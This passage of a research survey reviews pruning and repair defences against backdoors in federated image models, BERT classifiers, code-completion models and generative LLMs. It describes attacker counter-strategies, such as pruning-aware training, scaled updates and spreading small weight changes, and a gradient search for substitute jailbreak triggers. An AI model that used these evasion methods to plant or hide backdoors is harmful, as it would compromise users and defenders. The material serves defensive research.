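Fine-tuning recovered some clean accuracy on all three datasets, but its effect on the backdoors varied. On MNIST, the average attack success rate was lower with fine-tuning than without it. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost four percentage points but also raised the average attack success rate from 1.9% to 6.4%, a trade-off some defenders would accept. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by only 0.4 points and increased the average attack success rate from 13.0% to 32.7%.

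The individual CIFAR-10 results are worse than the average suggests. Pruning alone had cut the success rates of four of the nine backdoors to 12% or less. After the clients fine-tuned the network and the server again removed extreme weights, those four backdoors worked between 45.8% and 49.9% of the time. Four of the ten clients doing the fine-tuning were attackers, and they could teach the backdoor to the neurons that remained after pruning.

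In Fine-Pruning, fine-tuning on clean data often removed what remained of a backdoor, but in these experiments fine-tuning could restore one. A federated server would need some trusted clients or its own clean images to get the same benefit.

Wu and colleagues compared their full method with Neural Cleanse, a single-party defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger and then uses it to repair the model. They gave Neural Cleanse the test images as clean data. It reduced attack success on MNIST to 3.8%, slightly lower than their own method did, but clean accuracy fell to 93%. Attack success was still 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 47.9% on CIFAR-10.

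### Attackers who know the defence

The 2022 version describes three ways to attack the method. An attacker can lie about which neurons are active. The attacker can also obtain the final list of pruned neurons and train its backdoor into the remaining ones, as in the pruning-aware attack on Fine-Pruning. Or it can keep its own weights small during training, so that the server finds no extreme values to remove.

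Wu and colleagues report that none of these made much difference when one client in ten was an attacker, but they give no figures. They explain that each step counters attacks that evade the other. A backdoor that avoids dormant neurons needs extreme weights to override the neurons used for the main task, and one that avoids extreme weights needs many dormant neurons, which pruning removes. They do not describe testing an attacker who avoids both dormant neurons and extreme weights, for instance by making the trigger suppress the neurons that support the correct label.

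They also varied the number of attackers on MNIST from one to all ten of the clients. As the number of attackers grew, pruning no longer identified the backdoor neurons, because more clients voted to keep them. The complete method still stopped most backdoors even when attackers were in the majority, because it also removes extreme weights, which requires no information from the clients.

The way the data were divided probably made the votes unreliable. With three classes per client, about three of the ten clients hold any given digit. A neuron used only to recognise 7s would look dormant to the other seven clients and might get just three votes to keep it. A neuron used only by the backdoor would get one vote, from the attacker. Three attackers could erase that small difference. In a layer with such specialised neurons, the server would then have to cut ordinary neurons along with the backdoor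 neurons.

In these tests, every client also took part in every round, which is rare in practice and lets several attackers act together. One further experiment had 50 clients, five of them attackers, and the server picked between 5 and 25 clients at random each round. The defence worked about as well as before, though it was again tested only on MNIST.

Researchers who design attacks have judged the available defences less effective. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (2024) reports that several countermeasures, including network pruning, did not give satisfactory protection against the attack it introduces. Fang and Chen likewise conclude that the federated defences they evaluated remain vulnerable to advanced attacks.

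 Fang and Chen likewise conclude that the federated defences they evaluated remain vulnerable to advanced attacks.

### Flipping updates instead of deleting neurons

Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, kept the search for dormant neurons but changed what the server does with them. Their method works on the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. The server runs a small set of clean images through the global model and finds the inputs to this layer that are least active. For each weight attached to such an input, it looks up the value from before training, works out how far training moved it, and moves it the same distance in the opposite direction:

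new weight = starting weight − (trained weight − starting weight).

The server raises the activation limit in small steps, flipping more weights each time, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount of at most 3.5 percentage points. It then rescales the layer to restore the overall size of its weights. This requires a record of the starting weights, which a federated server has but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't.

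For example, suppose a weight starts at 0.1 and training raises it to 0.9. Pruning sets it to 0, while flipping sets it to 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. If the trigger gives the input an activation of 3, the weight contributes 2.7 towards the attacker's label in the poisoned model, nothing after pruning, and −2.1 after flipping. On a clean image the activation is close to zero, so neither change has much effect.

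The difference between pruning and flipping matters when the server misses part of the backdoor. If three such inputs respond to the trigger and the server finds only two, pruning leaves 2.7 in the attacker's favour. Flipping leaves 2.7 − 2.1 − 2.1 = −1.5, because the two flipped inputs outweigh the one the server missed.

Ding and colleagues tested FLAIN against plain pruning of the same layer. Four of the ten clients were attackers, who poisoned 30% of their data. In one set of tests, the clients had similar data and every attacker used the whole trigger, while in the other, the clients' data differed and each attacker used only part of the trigger. The table gives the range of attack success rates over three backdoors. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes.

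| Dataset | Clients' data | No defence | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Similar | 100% | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| EMNIST | Similar | 99.9–100% | 0–0.3% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Similar | 99.0–99.4% | 0.2–54.4% | 0–0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 97.1–97.4% | 14.5–84.1% | 0–0.3% |
| MNIST | Different | 100% | 0.1–0.2% | 0% |
| EMNIST | Different | 99.7–99.9% | 0–3.0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Different | 97.7–99.1% | 56.0–77.0% | 0.2–3.6% |
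| CIFAR-10 | Different | 91.9–97.4% | 79.2–92.2% | 1.7–1.9% |

Pruning worked on handwriting but mostly failed on photographs, even though the server had clean images and didn't have to rely on clients' votes. FLAIN reduced attack success on the CIFAR-10 photographs to under 2% in every case, but when the clients' data differed, accuracy on clean photographs was 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points lower than with no defence. Ding and colleagues' pruning baseline omitted the 2022 method's removal of extreme weights, so these experiments don't test that whole method.

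The results suggest that dormancy helps identify neurons that matter to the backdoor but may not identify all of them. If the arithmetic above explains FLAIN's advantage, flipping can overpower a backdoor without removing every part of it. In that case, FLAIN's low attack success rates are weaker evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in a few weights than equally low rates after pruning would be.

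The number of attackers affected pruning much more than FLAIN. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, pruning stopped the backdoor when 10% of the clients were malicious, but it substantially reduced clean accuracy and became much less effective as that share grew. FLAIN kept attack success near zero even when half the clients were malicious. Heavier poisoning made FLAIN slightly more effective, as it sometimes did for ANP. On CIFAR-10, attack success after FLAIN was 3.1% when the attackers poisoned 20% of their data and 1.0% when they poisoned 60%. Ding and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the defence and keeps the backdoor's neurons active on clean images.

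In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) adjust the global model instead of choosing neurons to prune, because they regard overlap between the backdoor and the task as the main weakness of pruning. They also argue that voting on neurons fails when an attacker spreads the backdoor widely. Each client selects suspicious-looking training images and trains a small generator to imitate them. The server averages the generators and uses the averaged generator to produce images that resemble triggered ones. After training, the server adjusts the global model to give every class the same probability on these images while still classifying clean images correctly.

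In tests with up to 40% malicious clients, the method reduced attack success to as little as 3.88%, with clean accuracy above 91%. But Wehbi and colleagues assume that attackers poison their data but otherwise follow the procedure honestly, so their threat model excludes an attacker who submits a useless generator.

### Attackers who make the backdoor stronger

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that an attacker can overcome any defence that only repairs the finished model. They describe an attack by *δ*, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filtering or limiting the clients' updates works best when *δ* is large, because malicious updates then stand out. Removing a backdoor afterwards works best when *δ* is small, since the defence can change the model only so much before clean accuracy suffers. An attacker facing a removal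 defence can therefore scale up its updates until erasing the backdoor would also ruin the model.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and an attacker who knows the server's method and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. To remove backdoors, the server fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean images, with unusually large learning steps and a cap on the size of each gradient. This removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client. When that client scaled up its updates, the backdoor still worked 87.5% of the time after fine-tuning, and with eight malicious clients it worked 98.7% of the time. The defences that acted only during training also failed, with between one and four malicious clients.

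Combining the two types did better. Three combinations withstood eight malicious clients out of 20, with attack success rates of 13.7%, 26.9% and 35.5%. Clean accuracy was between 74.9% and 79.6%, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model under the same attack. Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations undefeated, but they treat any attack success rate below 50% as safe, so they count a defence as successful even when the backdoor works more than a third of the time. Three other combinations failed, two of them against only two malicious clients.

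None of these experiments used pruning. Fenaux and colleagues discuss a 2020 defence they call "Fine-tune & Prune", which is apparently the method of Wu and colleagues. They argue that it must fail because both of its parts are removal defences, but they did not test it. Their description also omits the step that removes extreme weights, which stopped many of the backdoors that pruning had missed. A scaled-up backdoor might leave the kind of large weights that this step deletes.

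It need not, however, because *δ* measures the total change, not the number of weights changed. Changing one weight by 1 gives the same distance as changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 each. The single large change would be easy to find and delete, but the many small ones leave no extreme weights. An attacker who controls its own training can aim for many small changes, and the server may then be unable to judge how much of the model to repair from the size of individual weights or the number of neurons that respond to the trigger.

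## Pruning experiments on BERT-sized language models

BERT is a transformer that reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers that can be used for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The standard version has about 110 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Most users download a copy that somebody else has pretrained on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on their own labelled examples. An attacker can take a clean copy, train it on poisoned examples to add a backdoor, and upload the result. Fine-tuning on the user's clean data may leave the backdoor in place, because those data almost never contain the trigger.

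The simplest triggers are rare strings such as "cf" or "bb". A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. For example, "The plot made no sense" might become "When you think about it, the plot made no sense." A stylistic trigger is a writing style, such as that of the Bible. A defender can't find syntactic or stylistic triggers by looking for a single word, and ordinary sentences can contain them too.

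### Dormancy in a language model

For each token, an attention head assigns attention weights that sum to 1 across the tokens of the text. It therefore always attends to something and has no off state like a dormant neuron's. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly passes on an average of the whole text, which the model may use.

Dormant neurons can be pruned from language models too, but this can reduce clean accuracy before it disables a backdoor. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested Fine-Pruning on backdoored pretrained models. Light pruning lowered clean accuracy but left the triggers working, and heavier pruning sharply reduced both clean accuracy and the triggers' effectiveness. In the image and speech networks that Liu and colleagues pruned, ordinary backdoors had failed before clean accuracy did.

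Pruning weights by size did no better in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which tested a backdoored model that retrieves documents for a search system. On one set of questions, the system's answers scored 54.0% without the trigger and 25.6% with it. After the experimenters pruned 30% of the weights this way and fine-tuned the model on clean data, the scores were 54.2% and 25.5%.

### PURE

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed a counterpart to dormancy for attention heads. BERT adds a marker to the start of each text and classifies the text from the marker's final representation. Their defence, PURE, scores a head by how unevenly it divides the marker's attention. If the *n* tokens of a text receive shares *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the score is the variance

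Σ (*a*ⱼ − 1/*n*)² / (*n* − 1).

If a head splits its attention equally among four tokens, the variance of the shares is 0. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.09. If the head attends to only one token, the variance is 0.25, the maximum.

Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor using four rare words as triggers and examined the last layer. In five of its 12 heads, more than 90% of the marker's attention went to the trigger "bb". One of these heads had an average variance below 0.0005 on clean reviews and above 0.0035 on triggered ones, where the maximum was about 0.0039. PURE therefore uses low variance on clean text as a sign that a trigger may control the head.

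The defender fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data and removes heads in order of variance, lowest first, until accuracy on separate clean examples falls below 85%. The defender then removes the same heads from the original downloaded model and fine-tunes what is left.

Pruning misses some heads that the trigger affects. One head in the last layer attended mostly to "bad" in a clean sentence and to "bb" once the trigger was present. Its variance was high on clean text, so PURE would keep it, and deleting it might have hurt the task. PURE handles such heads through attention normalisation, a penalty during fine-tuning on

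√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ²).

For four tokens, this value is 1 when all the attention goes to one token and 0.5 when the attention is spread equally. The penalty discourages every remaining head from concentrating its attention on a single word, and it is stronger in layers whose heads had low variance.

Zhao and colleagues measured attack success by the label flip rate, the share of triggered negative reviews that the model classifies as positive. They tested three attacks that use rare words as triggers. BadNets poisons only the data. RIPPLe and layer-wise poisoning (LWP) also change the training procedure so that the backdoor survives the user's fine-tuning, and LWP plants it in every layer. The user always fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, while the attacker used SST-2 or one of two other review collections.

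| Attack | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Normalisation only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 83.2% | 34.9% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| BadNets | Yelp | 99.0% | 52.9% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 100% | 46.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 97.4% | 57.5% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| RIPPLe | Yelp | 100% | 15.5% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 100% | 25.7% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
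| LWP | IMDB | 98.3% | 21.1% | 83.6% | 14.6% |
| LWP | Yelp | 99.8% | 61.8% | 53.5% | 16.9% |
| LWP | SST-2 | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 71.1% |

PURE nearly eliminated the BadNets and RIPPLe backdoors, given that even an unpoisoned BERT model had a flip rate of 8.3%. It never lowered clean accuracy by more than 2.8 percentage points compared with fine-tuning alone. But normalisation without any pruning did about as well against these two attacks, and it doesn't require finding the affected heads, so PURE's success against them is poor evidence that the backdoor was in a few heads.

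Against LWP, with IMDB as the attacker's data, adding pruning to normalisation cut the flip rate from 83.6% to 14.6%. When the attacker had the same data as the user, the flip rate was still 71.1% with both, which fits the idea that pruning works poorly against a backdoor spread over all the layers. The results of pruning alone also varied widely between runs. Against BadNets with IMDB data, the standard deviation over five runs was 35 points, as large as the average, so pruning probably removed the important heads in some runs and missed them in others.

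### Six ways to choose heads

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares other ways of choosing which heads to prune, and tests them against syntactic and stylistic triggers. The model is BERT, although the title refers to LLMs. The method needs a private clean dataset, although the introduction describes a defence that works without clean data. In these experiments the defender had 60,570 clean labelled sentences for fine-tuning, over a hundred times the number of images that Wu and Wang used for ANP.

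Their gradient method gives head *h* the score

*I*(*h*) = Σ over batches of ‖∂*L*/∂*W*(*h*)‖,

where *L* is the model's error on a batch of clean sentences and *W*(*h*) is the head's key weights, which help determine where it attends. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*W*(*h*) lists how fast the error changes with each of these weights, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If a head had only two key weights, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 in one batch and 0 and 0.1 in the next, its score would be 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The method removes the lowest-scoring heads in small groups until validation accuracy falls below 85%, then restores the most important heads from the last group. As in PURE, the defender applies the cuts to the original download and fine-tunes it.

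The other five strategies are:

- layer-wise pruning, which removes the lowest-variance heads, from 20% of them in early layers to 80% in deep ones;
- gradient pruning with sparsification, which adds penalties on the size of the weights during fine-tuning;
- randomised pruning, which removes heads at random to make several models and combines them;
- reinforcement learning, in which a program usually removes the lowest-variance head but sometimes picks one at random;
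- Bayesian pruning, which switches off random parts of the network repeatedly, measures how uncertain each head is, and removes the least uncertain ones.

The table gives their results on SST-2, along with the flip rates that Zhao and colleagues measured for a BERT model without a backdoor.

| Method | Syntactic: flip rate | Syntactic: clean accuracy | Stylistic: flip rate | Stylistic: clean accuracy |
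|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor, fine-tuning only | 25.47% | 92.10% | 17.80% | 92.10% |
| Fine-tuning only | 41.73% | 91.94% | 35.37% | 92.26% |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35% | 91.53% | 28.22% | 91.29% |
| PURE | 34.53% | 91.55% | 29.53% | 91.67% |
| Gradient | 31.71% | 91.61% | 30.29% | 91.32% |
| Layer-wise | 37.35% | 92.55% | 33.01% | 92.53% |
| Gradient with sparsification | 33.62% | 92.69% | 31.56% | 90.96% |
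| Randomised | 37.54% | 92.42% | 32.31% | 92.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54% | 92.70% | 28.11% | 92.83% |
| Bayesian | 37.37% | 92.61% | 29.52% | 92.59% |

The best pruning method lowered the flip rate by about 10 percentage points for the syntactic trigger and 7 for the stylistic one, compared with fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning with larger steps did almost as well, with flip rates 1.6 and 0.1 points higher than the best pruning methods. Those differences could be due to chance, because Zhao and colleagues, who also tested fine-tuning with larger steps, report standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.8 points for its flip rates.

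Pruning can't be expected to bring these flip rates to zero, and some of the flips that remain may be ordinary mistakes rather than effects of the backdoor. Rewriting a negative review in another structure or style can make its meaning less clear, which is probably why the unpoisoned model also labeled many rewritten reviews positive. Pruning may add errors too, since the unpoisoned model's flip rates rose to 30.28% and 23.22% when Zhao and colleagues applied PURE to it.

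Chapagain and colleagues probably took the results for the four baselines from Zhao and colleagues, since the flip rates and accuracies match to the last decimal, as do all but one of the standard deviations. This makes the comparison with the new strategies less direct, because Zhao and colleagues tested on 872 sentences, while Chapagain and colleagues describe a test set of 6,730. Zhao and colleagues also found that PURE's pruning step without normalisation had a flip rate of 27.43% for the stylistic trigger, lower than that of any of the six new strategies, but the new table omits this result.

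Chapagain and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of clean sentences before and after gradient pruning, and took the shift as a sign that the backdoor was gone. But clean sentences don't contain the trigger, and pruning followed by fine-tuning would shift the representations even if the backdoor remained.

The paper doesn't report how many heads most strategies removed. If the layer-wise rate rises evenly from 20% to 80%, that strategy removed about half of the 144 heads. Clean accuracy was still 92.55% after fine-tuning, so the model could do the task without many of its heads, but the syntactic flip rate fell by only 4.4 points. Either the backdoor also works without many of the heads, or the strategy removed the wrong ones.

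### Repairing suspicious heads

Variance is a natural test for a trigger that draws a head's attention to one word, but a trigger based on sentence structure may not do that. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, a 2026 conference paper, Jin, Li and colleagues looked for heads that begin to behave alike. They compared pairs of heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two heads divide their attention in the same proportions. In a larger model, Llama 2, with a syntactic backdoor, the most similar 1% of pairs scored at least 0.885 on clean prompts and 0.972 on triggered ones. Jin, Li and colleagues suggest that many heads converge on the trigger because it is such an easy cue.

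Each head then gets a safety score,

1 − [*α* × *s* + (1 − *α*) × *g*],

where *s* is its highest similarity to any other head, *g* is its influence on the model's error, scaled so that the largest value is 1, and *α* sets the balance. Heads with low scores are suspicious. Chapagain and colleagues pruned heads with little influence on the error, whereas here a large influence counts against a head. Both rules could be right, because a backdoor head may matter little on clean text and a great deal on triggered text. But the second rule then depends on seeing triggered text. In the use that Jin and colleagues describe, the defence waits for an input that makes the heads unusually similar and uses it to find the suspicious ones. That makes the search easier than it is for a defender with only clean data.

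The method keeps the suspicious heads and trains their attention to match the average of the safe ones. It then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. In the best setting, the learning rate was 40 times higher for safe heads than for suspicious ones. On BERT, Jin and colleagues tried five attacks on each of two tasks, classifying sentiment and classifying news topics. Without a defense, the attacks worked at least 90% of the time. Pruning dormant neurons left success rates of 21.2% to 39.2%, PURE left 17.0% to 35.3%, and repairing heads left 9.9% to 21.7%. The gap was widest for syntactic triggers. On the sentiment task, PURE left their success rate at 35.3% and repair left it at 15.7%, with clean accuracy slightly higher than before the repair.

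When Jin and colleagues aligned the suspicious heads without fine-tuning afterwards, the attacks succeeded 10.4% to 26.5% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by 4.5 to 12.8 percentage points. They explain that the suspicious heads may also carry information needed for the task. If so, the backdoor can't be separated from the task by selecting whole heads, even if it involves only a few of them. Fine-tuning can still repair the model because the heads can relearn the task information.

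### Replacing parts with those of another model

Tong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, replace parts of the backdoored model with the same parts of another model trained on a similar task. They split each layer into six modules, four for attention and two for the MLP. Their method, Guided Module Substitution, starts from a full replacement and gradually puts original modules back to recover accuracy. It chooses among the options by the score

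(1 − *α*) × (fall in attack success) + *α* × (1 − loss of accuracy),

with *α* normally set to 0.4. To estimate the two quantities, the defender uses the suspect training data. A random sample stands in for clean text, and the examples that a detector finds most suspicious stand in for triggered text. This defender thus has some idea of what the trigger looks like, unlike a defender using PURE.

The table shows attack success on SST-2 for RoBERTa-large, a larger, 24-layer variant of BERT. The replacement parts came from a model trained on IMDB reviews.

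| Model | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Synonyms | Syntax | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 4.1% | 2.2% | 12.8% | 16.5% | 95.9% |
| Backdoored | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 95.4–96.3% |
| After PURE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.9% |
| IMDB model alone | 7.4% | 4.3% | 10.8% | 13.7% | 89.1% |
| After substitution | 4.5% | 1.9% | 9.7% | 10.4% | 91.2–92.5% |

PURE's attack success rates of zero are not evidence that it removed the poisoning, because a model that gave every sentence the same label could also produce them. Tong and colleagues attribute these results to PURE's stopping rule, saying that a well-trained model starts so far above the accuracy limit that PURE removes too many heads before reaching it. On BERT itself, PURE kept clean accuracy above 91% but left attack success rates of 10.7% to 66.4%. Substitution left attack success rates of 9.8% to 27.4%,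 but its clean accuracy was lower, at 86.8% to 88.8%.

Substitution removed the backdoors from RoBERTa-large, but the IMDB model that supplied the replacement modules did nearly as well alone, with low attack success rates and accuracy only 2 to 3 percentage points lower. A news classification task gives a better test, because the replacement model scored only 70.2% on it. The combined models scored 90.4% to 92.6%, and the attacks succeeded at most 6.5% of the time. The remaining original modules must have contributed much of this accuracy without restoring the backdoor, which supports the assumption that a backdoor can be separated from the rest of the model.

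The success of module substitution is weaker evidence that poisoning affects few weights. A single module of RoBERTa-large has a million weights or more, and the search begins by replacing every module, so it can succeed even if the poisoning changed most of the model. Substitution needs another model that can do the affected part's job, whereas pruning needs the model to work without that part. When the backdoor and the task share weights, the requirement for substitution is much easier to meet.

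Tong and colleagues also replaced the same modules they had replaced for the rare-word backdoor in models with other backdoors. On SST-2, this reduced attack success to 9.8% for the inserted sentence, 22.3% for synonyms and 13.2% for syntax. Different backdoors may depend on the same modules, or replacing that many modules may disrupt any of them.

Replacing parts of a backdoored model can work even when the new parts come from a model with a different backdoor. Parts from a model with a syntactic backdoor reduced the success rate of a rare-word backdoor from 100% to 4.5%. When both models had the same backdoor with the same trigger, the attack still worked every time. Tong and colleagues conclude that a backdoor depends on a path through several modules, which breaks when the modules no longer fit together. If that is right, a defender might stop a backdoor by replacing only part of it,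 and the amount replaced would not show how large the backdoor is.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the repaired models and a model that had never been poisoned on a small dataset that included 0.1% of the original poisoned training set. Attack success rose from 4.1% to 9.5% in the never-poisoned model, from 3.8% to 11.9% in the model repaired by substitution, and from 6.3% to 19.4% in the model pruned with PURE. The pruned model learned the backdoor more readily than the never-poisoned one, so pruning had probably left some of the backdoor in place.

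## Pruning experiments on generative language models

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time instead of picking one label for a whole text, as a classifier such as BERT does. A backdoor in a generative model can make it suggest insecure code, refuse harmless requests or explain how to commit a crime. Defenders have no single accuracy figure to watch while pruning, so researchers use several indirect measures, such as coding tests and another language model's grades of the answers.

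### Code-completion models

Some of the earliest tests involved models that suggest code to programmers. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two such models by adding files to their training data. One attack taught the models to suggest ECB, a weak encryption mode, whenever a programmer had to choose a mode, and another taught them to suggest SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections. An attacker can't insert a trigger into other people's programs, so the trigger was a situation that occurs in ordinary programming. In targeted attacks, the trigger also included text that identified one project's files.

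One model was based on GPT-2, an early transformer. The other, Pythia, used an older design that reads a program one element at a time. Schuster and colleagues used Fine-Pruning as the defence, removing the 80% of units in the last layer with the lowest activations and then fine-tuning the model on clean code. The table shows how often the model suggested the insecure option first. Accuracy is how often the right completion was among the model's top five suggestions.

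| Model | Insecure option | Before poisoning | Poisoned | After Fine-Pruning | Accuracy, poisoned → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0% | 100% | 0% | 92.6% → 90.5% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 0.1% | 92.6% → 90.3% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0% | 39.5% | 7.3% | 88.6% → 81.6% |
| Pythia | SSLv3, targeted | 0% | 96.7% | 33.3% | 88.7% → 81.6% |

Fine-Pruning removed the backdoors from GPT-2 but only weakened them in Pythia. Schuster and colleagues still considered it a poor defence because it lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for GPT-2 and 7 for Pythia. The poisoned data had not lowered accuracy.

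In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) poisoned 0.2% of the files used to fine-tune CodeGen, a transformer with 350 million weights. Their simplest attack put insecure code into the files openly. A second hid the same code in comments, and a third never included the complete insecure line, so the model had to fill in a missing word from the surrounding code.

Schuster and colleagues had pruned a single layer, but Aghakhani and colleagues considered 81,920 neurons across all 20 layers. Accuracy on clean files first dropped noticeably after they removed 4% of the neurons, and again at 8%, so they tested both levels. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean files. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten suggestions was insecure. After 4% pruning and ten passes through the clean files, the success rate fell from 80% to 55% for the open attack,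 from 77.5% to 52.5% for the one in comments, and from 55% to 25% for the one with the missing word. Pruning 8% gave similar results. The share of programming problems the model could solve within 50 attempts fell from about 14.5% to 13.2%.

The defence also depended on the fine-tuning files being clean. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poisoned files among the 10,000, three passes of fine-tuning had no effect on any of the attacks. After ten passes, the open attack still worked on 65% of prompts.

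In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) pruned the same proportions of neurons (4% and 8%) in the same model and got much better results. With one of their triggers, a software licence notice, the model gave at least one insecure suggestion on 84% of prompts before the defence and 29% after 4% pruning and fine-tuning. The pruned model did so on 23% of prompts even without the trigger, so the trigger made little difference. For the most resistant backdoor, which weakened the protection of stored passwords, the rate fell from 91% to 48% with 4% pruning and to 39% with 8%. The defence did not reduce the model's coding ability.

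The main change from the 2023 defence was the amount of clean data. Rubel and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned model on 3 gigabytes of clean code, about as much as the data they had poisoned. They acknowledge that obtaining this much trusted code is as hard as obtaining clean training data, and a defender who had it could train on it from the start.

These results give little evidence about where in the weights the backdoors were. None of the three studies tested fine-tuning without pruning, and fine-tuning may be responsible for most of the effect. The triggers were ordinary features of code, so a large clean dataset contains many examples in which the trigger appears with the right completion. Fine-tuning on those examples can correct the model directly, which it can't do for an invented trigger word that never appears in clean data.

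### Pruning by general importance

Larger models need a way to choose what to prune that takes less computation. The usual one is Wanda, a compression method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the input it receives. A weight of 0.8 whose input is usually about 0.05 scores 0.04, while a weight of 0.2 whose input is about 1 scores 0.2. Wanda would remove the larger weight first because it contributes less.

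*AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes a typical set-up for using Wanda as a defence. The defender runs Wikipedia text through the model to measure the inputs, then removes four weights from every group of eight, which is half of the weights covered. The reasoning is the same as for dormant neurons. If a trigger raises an input from 0.05 to 3, a weight of 0.8 on that input contributes 2.4 instead of 0.04, but the input stays small on Wikipedia text, so the weight looks dispensable.

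However, the fixed pattern removes exactly four weights from every group of eight, regardless of how many serve the backdoor. If five do, at least one survives, and a group of eight useful weights still loses four. Wanda also cannot identify a backdoor that uses weights the model needs for ordinary text.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested pruning independently in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for generative models. They planted five backdoors in Llama 2, using single words, phrases and combinations of words as triggers. In one set of tests the trigger made the model refuse a request, and in the other it made the model comply with a harmful one (jailbreaking). The table gives averages over the five triggers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

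| Defence | Success of refusal backdoors | Success of jailbreak backdoors | Perplexity in refusal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.66 |

CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal state consistent from one layer to the next, because a trigger tends to cause abrupt changes between layers. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, without changing the weights.

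Pruning weakened the refusal backdoors considerably but also made the model much worse at predicting text. CROW and CleanGen weakened them more without this loss. Pruning did not weaken the jailbreak backdoors. The benchmark's main results give an undefended success rate of 84.2% for jailbreaking, but its table of defences lists 96.1%, which makes pruning look slightly useful. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because the five figures behind that average are identical to those in the main results for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text.

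Refusal and jailbreak backdoors may respond differently to pruning because safety training already teaches the model to refuse, which helps the first and hinders the second. A jailbreak backdoor only has to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Pruning half the weights could also weaken the model's tendency to refuse, and the model would then comply whether or not the backdoor survived. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning has this effect. A refusal backdoor has to produce a set phrase, which general damage to the model can disrupt. The repeat of the *Backdoor Attribution* experiment showed that a model can also keep refusing in slightly different words, so success rates for refusal backdoors may look too low after pruning.

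### How DeCNIP finds neurons to suppress

A defender who knew which neurons reacted to the trigger would not have to remove half the weights. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* introduces DeCNIP, which tries to find those neurons without knowing the trigger. It searches for a substitute trigger, as IMS does for images. DeCNIP is designed for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

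The method builds on two observations about backdoored models. First, a trigger doesn't have to be exact. In Llama 2, the planted trigger "BadMagic" made the model answer 70% of harmful questions, but "BadMag" worked on 66% and "Magic" on 36%. Second, adding the trigger to a harmful question makes the model's internal state in later layers more like its state for a harmless question. The designers conclude that the trigger works through this shift, so any string of tokens that produces the same shift should reveal the same neurons.

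Backdoored models may appear to tolerate inexact triggers partly because poisoning makes them less cautious in general. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama 2 models with jailbreak backdoors complied with about a third of harmful requests that contained no trigger, compared with 21% before the poisoning.

DeCNIP's search uses 50 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones:

1. Put three neutral tokens, "!!!", in front of each harmful question.
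2. Measure how far the model's output is from its output on harmless questions.
3. For each of the three positions, use the gradient to find replacement tokens that should reduce this difference, and keep those that do.
4. Make a batch of copies of the string, each with one randomly chosen replacement, and keep the best copy.
5. Test the string on the harmful questions, and save it if it produces harmful answers often enough.
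6. Repeat from step 3 to collect several strings.

The strings it found were mostly gibberish, such as "bear.Inject tactic", and were unrelated to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. In Llama 3.1, they succeeded on 81.7% of a separate set of harmful questions, compared with 81.1% for the planted triggers.

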